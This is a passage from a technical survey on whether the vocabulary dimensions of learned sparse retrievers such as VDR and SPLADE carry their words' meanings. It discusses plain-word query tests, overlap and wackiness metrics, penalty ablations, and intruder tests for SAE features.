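For a matching pair, training can raise this score only by raising the target's values on the words that the caption actually uses.

Some tokens, mostly rare or foreign ones, are not active in any query of a batch. Neither part of the loss would affect them directly, so a large random value there could persist. To deal with this, Zhou and colleagues added a contrastive mask to the image model, which divides the leftover tokens among the queries. If 8,192 tokens are left over in a batch of 4,096 pairs, each query receives two. The mask switches these tokens on in the query and off in the query's own target. They can then add only to the scores of mismatched pairs, so training pushes their values down.

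The text model learned from MS MARCO and did without the mask. The image model learned from 15 million captioned pictures.

### What the test measures

In the test, no neural network processes the query, and the score is again the sum of the target's values on the query's words.

The table repeats the example photos' scores for the words "dog" and "boat" and shows the effect of swapping two names in all the photo embeddings.

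| | Original names | *dog* and *guitar* exchanged | *water* and *guitar* exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo: dog on a boat | 1.5 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Photo: dog on a sofa | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Photo: guitarist on a boat | 0.7 | 1.6 | 0.7 |

Swapping *dog* and *guitar* ranks the guitarist first, because a fixed list of words can't make the same swap, as a learned query could. The last column shows a mistake that this query doesn't detect.

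The test gives evidence about the content and presence claims together, for the words that queries contain. The use claim also holds for the test's own score, because that score is constructed to depend only on those words. But the test does not show what the score of a learned query depends on.

### Results on text and on images

Zhou and colleagues tested the text model, without further training, on 12 datasets from BEIR, a benchmark that collects retrieval tasks from different fields. Plain-word queries averaged 44.6 NDCG@10 and learned queries 44.5. A dense retriever of the same size, trained in much the same way, averaged 35.8. BM25 averaged 41.1. It is a formula that uses no neural network and adds up the words shared by query and passage, giving rare words more weight.

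The figure for learned queries slightly overstates their performance because it uses the best $k$ for each dataset. With $k$ fixed at 768, they averaged 43.9. Plain lists did better on eight of the 12 datasets, including by 2.9 points on HotpotQA, but did worse by 2.1 points on Touché-2020. With $k$ set to 0, learned queries contain only their original words, with learned weights, and they averaged 43.5. So neither learned weights nor expansion words helped much on these datasets, perhaps because what the query encoder had learned from MS MARCO questions transferred poorly. On MS MARCO itself, learned queries did slightly better, with an MRR@10 of up to 34.5, against 33.8 for plain lists.

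The two kinds of query gave very different results on images. The table gives results for finding a photo from its caption, alongside those of CLIP-BERT, a dense model of similar size and training.

| | VDR, learned queries | VDR, plain-word queries | CLIP-BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, Recall@1 | 17.4 | 11.8 | 13.6 |
| COCO, Recall@10 | 49.7 | 38.6 | 45.1 |
| Flickr30k, Recall@1 | 32.4 | 21.1 | 27.8 |
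| Flickr30k, Recall@10 | 70.7 | 52.8 | 65.9 |

Zhou and colleagues attribute the gap to the large amount of information in images that captions leave out. The caption's own words are then too few to identify the photo, so the query needs expansion words. Consistent with this, another of their results shows that learned queries still reached 15.8 on COCO and 31.7 on Flickr30k with $k$ cut from 512 to 32, so a few dozen extra words recovered most of the loss.

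But learned queries also differ from plain ones in their weights. In a plain list, "with" has the same weight as "giraffe", and "dog" has the same weight in "hot dog" as it does when it means the animal. Zhou and colleagues don't report an image result for learned weights without expansion words, which would separate the effect of the weights from that of the expansion words. The image values may also be less accurate than the text values, since the image encoder had to learn every name from captions.

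Still, the image results are cleaner evidence in one way. A passage often contains the query's words, so an encoder can score well by copying them, but a photo has no words to copy. The 11.8% chance of ranking the right photo first must therefore come from values that the encoder learned to associate with the right words.

### Training without the plain-word term

Zhou and colleagues also trained both models without the plain-word part of the loss. For images they used shorter training runs, so the scores with that part included are lower than those above.

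| | With the term | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| COCO, learned queries (Recall@1) | 13.7 | 14.1 |
| Flickr30k, learned queries (Recall@1) | 26.9 | 26.2 |
| ImageNet, choosing the right category (accuracy) | 29.3 | 26.4 |
| 12 BEIR datasets, learned queries (NDCG@10) | 44.5 | 43.5 |
| 12 BEIR datasets, plain-word queries (NDCG@10) | 44.6 | 40.3 |

Removing a component slightly improved finding photos from captions on COCO, so their summary of the image results, that removing any component hurts performance on all three datasets, is not quite right. The changes were small except on ImageNet.

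Removing the plain-word term changed the words much more. Zhou and colleagues averaged each token's value over the images of the COCO test set and looked at the 100 tokens with the highest averages. Without the term, these tokens were no longer related to the images, and their values were larger than before. This is the retriever mentioned earlier that works well with words unrelated to its input. It was more accurate on COCO than the readable version.

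They call this "disentanglement laziness". The model gives high values to tokens that are either extremely common or almost never occur in the data, and does most of its matching on this small part of the vocabulary. It uses these tokens together, as an ordinary dense embedding uses its unnamed coordinates. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the gate makes this worse, because large values pass the gate, which lets training enlarge them further. They compare this to mixture-of-experts models, which send each input to a few of many sub-networks, and where training tends to favour the same few over the rest.

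The name is a metaphor for a conjectured mechanism, since the averages show that meaningless words dominated but not how they came to do so. The image ablation covers only learned queries, so Zhou and colleagues did not run the plain-word test on the one model whose words had visibly lost their meaning. A steep drop on that model would have been the most direct evidence that the test detects such failures.

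On text, removing the term lowered the score by 4.3 points with plain-word queries and by only 1.0 with learned queries, so the test detected a change that ordinary accuracy mostly missed. The loss ranged from 8.3 points on TREC-COVID and 7.0 on Natural Questions to only 0.4 on NFCorpus. Even so, the score of 40.3 is well above the dense retriever's 35.8, which suggests that the dimensions largely kept the names they inherited from BERT.

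Part of the 4.3 points may also come from how words are weighted rather than from whether dimensions match their names. A learned query can give "the" a small weight and "giraffe" a large one, so the passage's values don't need to reflect how important each word is. When the query is a plain list of words, only the passage's values can reflect this. Training without the plain-word term may therefore have moved the weighting from the passages to the queries without changing which word each dimension stands for.

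### How far the score reflects readability

A plain-word query uses very few of the target's values, and expansion words that no query uses are never checked. In Zhou and colleagues' speed tests, the average text query had 6.8 words, while a passage embedding has at least 768 active tokens. If a photo of a dog on a boat has a high value on *guitar*, this hurts retrieval only when a query contains "guitar" and the photo outranks one that shows a guitar.

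The test also ignores anything that all targets have in common. If every photo's value on *boat* rose by 5, the scores in the example would be 6.5, 5.9 and 5.7, in the same order as before, even though *boat* would now be the strongest word for a photo of a dog on a sofa. VDR's training discourages such a shared increase because it also ranks the queries for each target, but the test ranks only the targets for each query. This is a serious weakness of the test, because the meaningless words in the ablation were strong on average across a whole collection.

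Datasets in which queries and passages share words inflate the score. BM25 reaches 41.1 without learning anything, so an encoder that weighted a passage's own words sensibly but chose its expansion words badly might come close to 44.6. Zhou and colleagues take their result partly as a sign of how much current retrieval tasks depend on overlapping and related terms. In a follow-up, *Semi-Parametric Retrieval via Binary Bag-of-Tokens Index*, Zhou, Dong and colleagues (2024) add that many BEIR datasets were built with the help of BM25 and so favour word matching. Overlap alone gives weak results, however. On Natural Questions, matching plain lists on both sides put a passage with the answer first for only 14.2% of the questions, and BM25 with the same vocabulary did so for 21.9%.

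The same follow-up gives the best evidence on how much the score depends on training. It reverses the test by keeping the learned query and reducing each passage to a list of its words. VDR was never trained on such pairs, but a new model, SIDR, was trained on them because its loss includes plain-word passages as well as plain-word queries.

| | 12 BEIR datasets (NDCG@10) | Natural Questions (answer in the top passage) |
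|---|---|---|
| VDR, plain-word passages | 16.1 | 12.3% |
| SIDR, plain-word passages | 32.5 | 39.8% |
| BM25 | 41.1 | 22.7% |

VDR scores 44.6 when the queries are plain and 16.1 when the passages are. It seems more likely that the score largely reflects which pairings occurred in training than how readable the embeddings are. If it measured readability, VDR's passage embeddings would be readable and its query embeddings would not, although both use the same vocabulary and start from BERT. Removing the plain-word terms from SIDR's loss lowered its score on Natural Questions with plain passages by 31.5 points.

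Another of SIDR's ablations supports the same conclusion. Zhou, Dong and colleagues represented each passage by only its own words but kept their learned weights. The weights should make this more informative than a plain list, yet the model scored 38.9% on Natural Questions, against 39.8% with the plain list. After they retrained the model with passages in this form, it scored 43.1%. An embedding can therefore do badly on such a test simply because training never used it in that form.

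Some of the lost accuracy comes from the query, not the target. Geng, Ru and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Competitive Search Relevance For Inference-Free Learned Sparse Retrievers*, used a version of SPLADE that encodes only the documents and gives every query word the value 1. When they weighted the query words by rarity, in both training and search, the average score on 13 BEIR datasets rose from 45.0 to 48.6. These weights come from counting words in a collection, so the names stay as fixed as before. A plain-word test with rarity weights would be fairer to the target embeddings, because it would not penalise them for a query that weights "what" and "kidney" equally.

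For these reasons, a plain-word score is hard to interpret alone. Comparing two versions of one model on the same data, as in the ablation on text, is more informative, but even then a lower score can come from a change in weighting.

### Later retrievers with plain-word queries

SPARTA, TILDE and SPLADE's document-only version all used plain-word queries in 2021, before VDR. The usual reason is speed. *Exploring $\ell_0$ Sparsification for Inference-free Sparse Retrievers* (2025) groups these systems with BM25 as "inference-free", because they need no neural network to encode a query when it arrives. In *Effective Inference-Free Retrieval for Learned Sparse Representations*, Nardini, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) found that encoding a query took 24 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, about ten times as long as the search itself.

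Later systems give query tokens different weights. *LightRetriever* (2025), which encodes documents with a large language model, weights each token by how often it occurs in the query. Nardini and colleagues learn one fixed score per token and look it up at search time. This gained 1.8 points on BEIR over SPLADE-v3-Doc, a strong model that gives every query word the value 1. The learned scores restore some freedom to rescale dimensions, but "boat" in a query still activates only the *boat* dimension, so the dimensions' names cannot be swapped.

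*SPARSEUP* (Formal, Erbacher and colleagues, 2026) reports recent results on the 13 BEIR datasets that Geng and colleagues used. The averages below leave out one of them, Quora, so that every row covers the 12 datasets on which Zhou and colleagues tested VDR.

| Model | Neural network for queries | Average NDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|
| VDR, plain-word queries | No | 44.6 |
| SPLADE-v3-Doc | No | 44.4 |
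| Geng and colleagues' model | No | 47.5 |
| OpenSearch doc-v3 | No | 51.9 |
| VDR, learned queries | Yes | 44.5 |
| SPLADE-v3 | Yes | 49.2 |
| SPARSEUP-v2 | Yes | 56.9 |

VDR's tie between the two kinds of query is not typical. SPLADE-v3 scores almost five points higher than its document-only counterpart. The best inference-free model in the table now beats VDR by more than seven points, but its dimensions are not necessarily more readable. Geng and colleagues' gains, for instance, came from rarity weights, more training data and distillation, which trains a model to imitate the scores of stronger ones. These can improve retrieval without making any word a better description of the text. Among models with encoded queries, SPARSEUP retrieves much better than SPLADE-v3, but Formal and colleagues write that its embeddings look less clean. For example, the word piece "cle" activates "cre", "Cole"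 and "cane".

The test is most informative for images, but there are fewer results to compare. *Sparse and Dense Retrievers Learn Better Together* (2025) produces vocabulary embeddings for photos but also encodes the caption, so its results are weak evidence about plain words. *Rethinking Sparse Lexical Representations for Image Retrieval* (2024) does search with plain keywords. A multimodal language model writes a text about each image, and BM25 matches the keywords to that text. The dimensions of such an embedding are words that a person can look up in the generated text, though that text may not describe the image correctly.

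## Measuring whether the active words fit the input

A plain-word query leaves most of a passage's active words unchecked, so several groups have directly scored how well the active words fit the text. Most of this work concerns SPLADE and models built like it.

### How SPLADE adds words

SPLADE's weights come from BERT's word-prediction layer, which scores how well each token would fit at each position in the text. The logarithm in SPLADE's formula turns a score of 1 into 0.69 and a score of 10 into only 2.40, so that no single word dominates. *SPLADE* (Formal, Piwowarski and Clinchant, 2021) added up these values over all positions. *SPLADE v2* (Formal, Piwowarski and colleagues, 2021) took the largest value instead, which raised MRR@10 on MS MARCO from 32.2 to 34.0.

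Expansion words arise because many tokens fit a given position. One passage in the original paper explains that exercises may correct bow legs. SPLADE gives the passage's words "bow" and "alignment" weights of 2.56 and 1.88, and drops "is" and "the". It adds "leg" (1.62), "exercise" (0.64), "bones" (0.63) and "treatment" (0.35), which all make sense. It also adds "arrow" (0.70), which relates to the wrong sense of "bow".

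Training then adjusts the weights with a contrastive loss and a penalty called FLOPS, named after the number of calculations a search requires. For $N$ texts in a batch, with $w_t^{(n)}$ as the weight of token $t$ in text $n$, the penalty is

$$\ell_{\mathrm{FLOPS}}=\sum_t\Bigl(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}w_t^{(n)}\Bigr)^2$$

Because of the square, one token with an average weight of 2 adds 4 to the penalty, while two tokens with an average weight of 1 each add a total of only 2. Spreading the same total weight over more of the vocabulary therefore lowers the penalty. On a sample of 10,000 passages, one SPLADE model dropped an average of 20 of a passage's own words and added 32 others. A version with a heavier penalty dropped 34 and added only 5.

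Like the contrastive loss, this penalty has no term that ties a word to its meaning. Kim, Lee and Won (2025) argue in *The Role of Vocabularies in Learning Sparse Representations for Ranking* that the penalty weakens the tie further by pushing the model to use the vocabulary sparsely and evenly.

### Overlap with the caption

In *Multimodal Learned Sparse Retrieval with Probabilistic Expansion Control*, Nguyen, Hendriksen and colleagues (2024) studied a case in which the words lost almost all their meaning. They froze two trained dense models for images and captions, BLIP and ALBEF, and trained a small network on top to turn each dense embedding into weights for the tokens of a vocabulary. The same network handles images and captions, and its final matrix starts from the vocabulary's vectors, as in SPLADE. They trained it to match the scores that the dense model gives to each image–caption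 pair.

They call the gap between what a query means and what its active words mean "semantic deviation". It is hard to measure directly, so they used two rough proxies. Let $\mathrm{top}_k$ be the $k$ tokens with the highest weights in the caption's embedding. Exact@k is the share of them that occur in the caption $c$:

$$\mathrm{Exact@}k=\frac{1}{k}\,\bigl|\{t: t\in c,\ t\in \mathrm{top}_k\}\bigr|$$

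Semantic@k gives partial credit for related words. A separate model supplies a fixed vector $f(t)$ for each token. Each active token receives its highest cosine with any token of the caption, and the measure averages these:

$$\mathrm{Semantic@}k=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{t\in \mathrm{top}_k}\ \max_{t'\in c}\ \cos\bigl(f(t),f(t')\bigr)$$

Suppose the two strongest tokens for "a dog on a boat" are "dog" and "puppy", and the cosine similarity between "puppy" and "dog" is 0.8. Then Exact@2 is 0.5 and Semantic@2 is 0.9.

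Nguyen and colleagues print the ten strongest words from each of two models for several inputs. One model could add any words during training, while the other's expansion was restricted.

| Input | Free expansion | Controlled expansion |
|---|---|---|
| Caption: "A man with a red helmet on a small moped on a dirt road" | comma, accent, quotation mark, yourself, natural, may, while, officer, english, ac | dirt, mo, motor, motorcycle, bike, red, riding, features, soldier, ##oot |
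| Caption: "A couple of dogs sitting in the front seats of a car" | comma, electric, stood, forest, national, master, help, arts, fc, hyphen | dogs, dog, car, backseat, seat, couple, vehicle, sitting, two, puppy |
| Photo of the dogs | stood, forest, national, electric, master, twice, grant, men, para, yet | dog, car, dogs, puppy, out, vehicle, pup, inside, early, open |

For the moped caption, the free model has an Exact@10 of 0 because none of its ten tokens is in the caption. The controlled model's ten tokens include "dirt" and "red", which are both in the caption and give it an Exact@10 of 0.2. They also include "mo", which raises the score to 0.3 if the tokenizer splits "moped" into "mo" and a remainder.

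The table below compares the two BLIP models on the 5,000 images in the COCO test set. The last column gives the average number of tokens active in both a caption and an image, over all possible caption-image pairs.

| Expansion | Recall@1 | Exact@20 | Semantic@20 | Shared active tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 53.4 | 2.5% | 42.0% | about 50 |
| Controlled | 51.9 | 25.0% | 63.2% | 11.8 |

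The free model retrieves slightly better, although its top 20 words include an average of only 0.5 words from the caption. Both models started from the dense BLIP model, which has a Recall@1 of 57.3.

The sample words show how the free model can do this. Its embeddings of the dog caption and the dog photo share five of their ten strongest words: "electric", "stood", "forest", "national" and "master". The controlled model's embeddings also share five: "dogs", "dog", "car", "vehicle" and "puppy". The word "forest" can match a caption to its photo as well as "dog" can, as with the exchanged names described earlier.

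### How the controlled model keeps its words

Nguyen and colleagues restrict expansion at random during training. Each batch allows expansion with probability $p$. In the other batches, training sets the weight of every token that isn't in the caption to zero, so the only way to raise a matching pair's score is to raise the photo's weights on the caption's own words. The probability $p$ rises in equal steps from 0 at the start of training to 1 in the last of 200 passes through the data.

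The schedule first ties the dimensions to their names and then lets the model add words where they help. Retrieval is worse without the second stage. A model that never expanded its captions had a Recall@1 of only 45.5. Nguyen and colleagues also tried a separate switch for each word, which held back common words for longer, but it made no significant difference. The first stage resembles the plain-word part of VDR's loss, except that the caption's words keep their learned weights.

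Without this control, the sparsity penalty did not keep the words meaningful. In the free BLIP model, making the penalty a hundred times stronger lowered Exact@20 on COCO from 6.9% to 2.5%.

### What overlap misses

Exact@k doesn't count good synonyms. Of the controlled model's ten words for the dog caption, only "dogs", "car", "couple" and "sitting" count, so Exact@10 is 0.4. "Puppy" and "vehicle" don't count, and neither do "dog" and "seat", because the caption has "dogs" and "seats". But the function words "a", "with" and "on" would each count in full for the moped caption.

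The caption's length also limits the score. The moped caption has only ten different words, so even a model that activated all of them would reach only about 50% at $k=20$. The controlled model's 25% is therefore better than it looks. But a high Exact@k can simply mean that the model copies its input. The model that never expanded activates only words from the caption, so it would score higher than the controlled model, yet it retrieves worst of all. Part of the controlled model's gain may also come from copying, because its training rewarded matches on the caption's own words.

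Semantic@k accounts for synonyms, but unrelated words probably score around 40%, because each one is compared with every word in the caption and only the best match counts. Across the two dense models, two datasets and two penalty strengths, the models with free expansion scored between 40.5% and 48.5%, although the printed examples look random. The 63.2% should therefore be compared with about 40%, not with zero. The measure also depends on the vectors $f(t)$, which may place "arrow" close to "bow" whatever the sentence is about.

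Neither measure applies to an image by itself. Nguyen and colleagues computed both from the embeddings of captions, so the scores give no direct evidence about the photos' words. For the photo of a dog on a boat, one could compare the active words with a caption. But if the caption doesn't mention the sea, *water* would count as an error even though it is plainly visible. COCO has about five captions per photo, and pooling them would reduce these false errors but not eliminate them. Photos are still more informative than captions, because when the controlled model gives a photo the words "dog", "car" and "puppy", it can't have copied them from the input.

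### Wacky weights and restricted vocabularies

Text models that add sensible expansion words also add strange ones. Mackenzie, Trotman and Lin (2021) found them while studying why searches with such models are slow, and described them in *Wacky Weights in Learned Sparse Representations*. SPLADE-v2 expanded the query mentioned earlier, "androgen receptor define", from four tokens to 25. Many additions were good, such as "hormone" (with a weight of 179), "definition" (162) and "meaning" (99), but the comma had a higher weight than "define" (59), which is in the query. The token "and" had a weight of 225 because the tokenizer splits "androgen" into "and" and "##rogen". A reader who doesn't know this would mistake it for the conjunction.

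In *Exploring the Representation Power of SPLADE Models*, Mackenzie, Zhuang and Zuccon (2023) later counted the words that SPLADE-v2 added to 6,980 MS MARCO queries. The most common was "him", added to 35% of the queries, followed by "ring" at 29%. "God" was also in the top ten, at 24%. The researchers suspected that the model stored useful signals in such words, so they retrained it with vocabularies that left it little else to use. Some of these vocabularies contained only new "latent" tokens, which had no names and started with random vectors. The table gives results for MS MARCO and for the 43 more thoroughly judged queries of the TREC 2019 deep learning track.

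| Vocabulary | MS MARCO, MRR@10 | MS MARCO, Recall@1000 | TREC 2019, NDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 30,522 tokens | 35.5 | 97.4 | 66.9 |
| All tokens except stopwords | 35.7 | 97.5 | 69.0 |
| 150 stopwords | 20.8 | 84.4 | 42.7 |
| 150 random tokens | 23.4 | 87.0 | 51.6 |
| 150 rarest tokens | 24.0 | 87.8 | 47.6 |
| 150 latent tokens | 24.6 | 86.6 | 53.1 |
| 768 random tokens | 28.4 | 92.9 | 56.0 |
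| 768 latent tokens | 29.1 | 92.5 | 51.3 |
| BM25 | 18.7 | 85.7 | 49.7 |

A model that represented every passage using only words like "is", "the" and "and" still beat BM25 on MRR@10, although it scored worse on the other two measures. Those words can't have described what the passages were about. Increasing the number of tokens helped much more than changing which tokens were used, and tokens without names worked about as well as tokens with them.

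This shows what SPLADE can do when no better words are available, but the full model doesn't seem to rely on stopwords. Training without them left accuracy unchanged or improved it slightly. When Mackenzie and colleagues deleted the 100 most common expansion words from the finished model's queries, MRR@10 fell only from 35.5 to 35.2. They concluded that their original suspicion was wrong.

Kim and colleagues came closer to testing a full-sized vocabulary without meaning. They trained two models with 100,000 output words on 263 million pairs of queries and page titles, mostly in Korean, from a search engine's click logs. The first model's output layer had already learned to predict these words in context, while the second's started from random numbers. MRR@10 on their test set was 68.5 for the first and 67.2 for the second, so most of the accuracy did not depend on starting with meaningful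 words. They conjecture that SPLADE's training gradually turns even words that start out meaningful into latent terms. But their evidence is retrieval accuracy, which can't show whether this happened to the first model's words.

These results can be reconciled with VDR's, where a random output layer ruined retrieval. Zhou and colleagues randomised only the passage side, so the passage encoder had to learn the mapping from content to dimensions that the query encoder already used. SPLADE uses one layer for both queries and passages, so any mapping can work because both sides share it.

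### A score for wackiness

Polyakov and colleagues wanted a definition of a wacky token that doesn't rely on someone's opinion of each word. Their score asks whether an expansion word is typical of the passages that the query retrieves. For a query $x$, the model retrieves a set $D_x$ of top passages from the collection $C$, which has $N$ passages. Each expansion token $t$ then receives a lexical importance:

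$$S(t,x)=\frac{\sum_{d\in D_x}\mathrm{count}(t,d)}{\sum_{d\in D_x}\mathrm{len}(d)}\cdot\log\frac{N}{|\{d\in C: t\in d\}|}$$

The first factor is how often the token occurs in the retrieved passages, and the second is larger for tokens that are rare in the collection. Suppose the passages retrieved for "androgen receptor define" have 1,000 tokens in total (the numbers are invented).

| Expansion token | Occurrences in the retrieved passages | Share of all passages that contain it | $S(t,x)$ |
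|---|---|---|---|
| hormone | 20 | 1% | 0.092 |
| comma | 50 | 95% | 0.003 |
| edmund | 0 | 0.01% | 0 |

Polyakov and colleagues calculate a token's wackiness by averaging $S(t,x)$ over all queries to which the model adds the token, rescaling the averages to run from 0 to 1, and subtracting the result from 1. A token with a wackiness of 1 is never typical of what its queries retrieve. For SPLADE-v2, the tokens with the highest wackiness include punctuation and proper names such as "edmund", "janet" and "winkler". Both the comma and "edmund" have low values of $S(t,x)$, the comma because it appears everywhere and "edmund" because it is absent from the results.

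To compare whole models, they sort the vocabulary from most to least wacky, divide it into equal bins and plot the mean wackiness of each bin. Each bin holds the same fraction of the vocabulary, so models with different vocabularies can be plotted together. The area under this curve, W-AUC, is higher for wackier models. They computed it from 10,000 MS MARCO queries. The table lists selected results, including a baseline, RM3, which takes its expansion words from the top passages of a first search.

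| Model | W-AUC | MS MARCO, MRR@10 |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 with RM3 | 0.833 | 19.4 |
| SPLADE-v2, L1 penalty | 0.934 | 33.8 |
| SPLADE-v3 | 0.947 | 40.3 |
| SPLADE-v2, retrained | 0.953 | 34.2 |
| SPLADE-v2, trained on Natural Questions | 0.976 | 18.7 |
| SPLADE-v2, built on ModernBERT | 0.985 | 34.0 |
| SPLADE-v2, built on DistilRoBERTa | 0.989 | 30.2 |

The L1 penalty adds up the weights in each text without squaring them, so unlike FLOPS, it doesn't reward spreading weight across the vocabulary. It gave the least wacky SPLADE model with almost no loss of accuracy. Polyakov and colleagues suggest that a strict limit on each text forces the model to activate meaningful words. That can't be the whole explanation, because Nguyen and colleagues also used an L1 penalty, and their free model still activated "forest" and "electric" for dogs in a car. Perhaps L1 helps a model keep meanings it already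 has. SPLADE starts with a complete word-prediction layer, whereas Nguyen and colleagues' network had to learn from scratch how to connect the dense embeddings to the vocabulary.

The models built on ModernBERT and DistilRoBERTa have vocabularies of about 50,000 tokens instead of 30,000, and they are the wackiest. Polyakov and colleagues think that a larger vocabulary leaves more room for signals in unrelated tokens. But these models also split text differently. The wackiest tokens of the ModernBERT version are mostly single capital letters and capitalised words, and "Now" appears twice, presumably with and without a space in front. When one word has several tokens, its occurrences are divided among them, which lowers the importance of each and makes the model look wackier. A fair test would change only the size of the vocabulary.

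The scale is also compressed. RM3 picks words because they are important in retrieved passages, yet its W-AUC is 0.833. A few tokens with very high averages probably set the top of the scale and push everything else toward 1.

A more basic problem is that each model is judged by the passages it retrieves. If adding "edmund" to the androgen query retrieved passages about people called Edmund, the word would be frequent in those passages and its wackiness would fall. A model that retrieves the wrong passages can also make a good expansion word look wacky. This may have happened to the version trained on Natural Questions, whose MRR@10 on MS MARCO is barely half that of the standard version. Scoring every model against the same passages, such as those people had marked as relevant, would avoid both errors, but it would still penalise a good synonym that the passages don't use.

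Polyakov and colleagues also computed the curves for passages, using each passage as a query, but these curves hardly distinguish the models. The researchers suspect that most MS MARCO passages have few close neighbours, so even good expansion words look atypical of the passages retrieved. The score is therefore useful mainly for queries, although most of the words stored in a SPLADE index belong to passages.

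### Removing the wacky words

To test whether wacky words matter for retrieval, Polyakov and colleagues ranked tokens by this score and deleted the wackiest from the queries' expansion words. They deleted the top 100, then larger sets up to the top 10,000 and beyond, and measured accuracy each time. For comparison, they deleted the same number of random tokens ten times and treated two standard deviations around the average accuracy as the range expected by chance.

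On MS MARCO, the dataset both models were trained on, deleting up to 1,000 wacky tokens did no more harm than deleting random ones, and slightly less for SPLADE-v2. When more were deleted, SPLADE-v3 lost considerably more accuracy than with random deletions, while SPLADE-v2 stayed within the range expected by chance. But the two models have similar W-AUC scores, so the number of wacky words in a model's queries is a poor guide to how much its ranking depends on them.

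SPLADE-v3's extra loss was largest for Recall@10 and almost vanished for Recall@1000. Polyakov and colleagues infer that the wacky words help rank the best candidates, while other words retrieve them.

They repeated the test on ten BEIR datasets that neither model had seen in training. On nine of them, deleting wacky tokens did as little harm as deleting random ones, or slightly less. The exception was Quora, where the task is to find duplicate questions. They conclude that the models use wacky tokens mainly to fit their training dataset.

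The comparison controls for the number of vocabulary entries deleted, but not for how often the queries activate them or with what weight. Deleting a token like "him", which SPLADE-v2 adds to a third of all queries, removes more from the scores than deleting a token it adds to one query in a thousand. If SPLADE-v3's wacky tokens are more active than average, deleting them would hurt retrieval more even if each unit of their weight carried no more signal than that of other tokens. A list of 10,000 tokens also covers a third of the vocabulary, so it must include many words that no reader would call wacky.

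### Noise or a private code

A word unrelated to the input could be noise that training never removed, or it could belong to a private code in which "forest", for example, regularly stands for something other than forests. A reader can learn something from the word only if it belongs to a code and they have worked out what it stands for.

Some strange words barely change the ranking because they have about the same weight in every passage. This is consistent with the small effect of deleting the words SPLADE-v2 adds most often.

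Stopwords can also carry information. *An Alternative to FLOPS Regularization to Effectively Productionize SPLADE-Doc* (Porco, Mehra and colleagues, 2025) studies the version of SPLADE that uses plain-word queries. In the paper's model, the most common token was active in 95.8% of all passages. For a passage that explains the term "disease burden", the strongest words were "what" (6.18), "is" (5.50) and "of" (5.10), and "disease" was only fourteenth. The list also contains "does", "how", a question mark, "definition" and "mean". These words describe the passage poorly, but they are the words of someone asking "what does disease burden mean?", so the weights may encode which kind of question the passage answers. The dimensions' names cannot have been swapped, because the queries are plain words, yet a reader would struggle to tell from the top of the list what the passage is about.

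Porco and colleagues changed the penalty to discourage such words. Their DF-FLOPS multiplies each token's average weight by a factor $a_t$ before squaring it:

$$\ell_{\mathrm{DF\text{-}FLOPS}}=\sum_t\Bigl(\frac{a_t}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}w_t^{(n)}\Bigr)^2$$

The factor is near 0 for tokens active in few passages and rises steeply to near 1 around a cutoff of 10%. It is re-estimated every 100 training steps because the common tokens change as the model trains. With this penalty, the list for the same passage starts with "burden", "disease", "estimates" and "effectiveness". It still contains "who", which is correct because the passage cites the World Health Organization. A fixed stopword list would have removed it.

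The new penalty was meant to speed up search, and it cut the average search time from 922 to 161 milliseconds. It also lowered MRR@10 on MS MARCO from 32.2 to 30.0, so the common words had been helping retrieval there. Accuracy rose on 12 of 13 BEIR datasets, including from 7.6 to 48.1 on Quora, so the common words had mostly hurt retrieval on other data. The exception was Natural Questions, whose queries, like those of MS MARCO, are questions that people typed into a search engine. Porco and colleagues suggest that the weights of common words had stored information specific to the training data, which agrees with what Polyakov and colleagues found by deleting wacky words.

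There is some evidence of a code in the stricter sense. Polyakov and colleagues noticed that names such as "Pedro" could stand for topics related to Latin America, and they found other such pairs. If "Pedro" is active on Latin American topics and little else, the dimension has a stable meaning and only its name is misleading. But they examined examples informally, and the connection between Pedro and Latin America is easy to guess. The same inspection might miss a code with arbitrary links.

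Other codes may have no word-by-word translation. Nguyen and colleagues' free model activates "stood", "forest" and "national" for both a photo and its caption, so these words are not noise, but that doesn't show that "forest" means dogs or cars. Each word may be active for a mixture of unrelated scenes, so that only the combination identifies this one, as in an ordinary dense embedding. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the meaningless words in their ablated VDR model work the same way.

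Measures of overlap cannot separate these cases, because they compare each word with the input and ignore which other inputs activate it. Counting how often words and concepts occur together across many inputs can help separate them. *From Tokens to Concepts* (2026) uses 10,000 passages to estimate how the activity of each SPLADE token relates to that of each feature in a variant whose dimensions are SAE features. Some features correspond to a single token, such as "canada" or "february", while others cover several synonyms or separate the meanings of an ambiguous token. If "Pedro" regularly occurred with one feature about Latin America, that would support translating the word as that concept, whereas weak links to hundreds of features would suggest noise or a code that works only in combination.

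## Intruder tests and predicting activations from descriptions

SAE features have no names to compare with the input, so researchers test whether the texts that activate a feature have something in common. In an intruder test, a judge has to pick out the one text that doesn't activate the feature from several that do. In a description test, a language model describes the feature from examples, and a judge uses the description to predict which new texts activate it.

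### Spotting the intruder

Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, trace the intruder test to Chang and colleagues, who used it on topic models in 2009. A topic model finds groups of words that tend to occur in the same documents. Chang and colleagues showed people several words from one group and one word from outside it, and asked them to find the outsider. "Guitar" is easy to spot among "dog", "cat", "horse" and "cow", but if the group's own words have nothing in common, people can only guess. In 2018, Subramanian and colleagues applied the test to sparse word embeddings.

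Park and colleagues used passages instead of words and a language model instead of people. For each feature, they took the nine MS MARCO passages that activate it most strongly and added a random passage that doesn't activate it. They then asked GPT-4.1 mini to find the intruder. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time.

| Active features per passage | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 32 | 0.859 |
| 48 | 0.829 |
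| 64 | 0.808 |
| 128 | 0.764 |

If the judge guesses at random whenever it doesn't recognise the common theme, a score of 0.859 means it recognised the theme in 84% of trials, and 0.764 means 74%. Increasing the number of active features per passage lets the SAE rebuild the dense embeddings more accurately but makes the individual features less coherent.

The test uses a tiny part of each feature's activity. The SAE has 24,576 features, so if 32 are active on each of 8.8 million passages, the average feature is active on more than 11,000 of them. Nine similar passages at the top show little about the rest. The intruder is also easy to spot, because a random web passage usually has a different topic. A feature that is active on anything medical could pass the test as easily as one that is active only on kidney stones.

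An intruder test can detect some of the alternative embeddings that retrieval accuracy can't. Rotating the axes would usually mix the contents of different dimensions, so the passages that activate each dimension most strongly would have less in common. But swapping the names *boat* and *guitar* wouldn't affect the result, because the judge never sees the names. The test therefore checks only the part of the content claim that says a dimension has some stable content.

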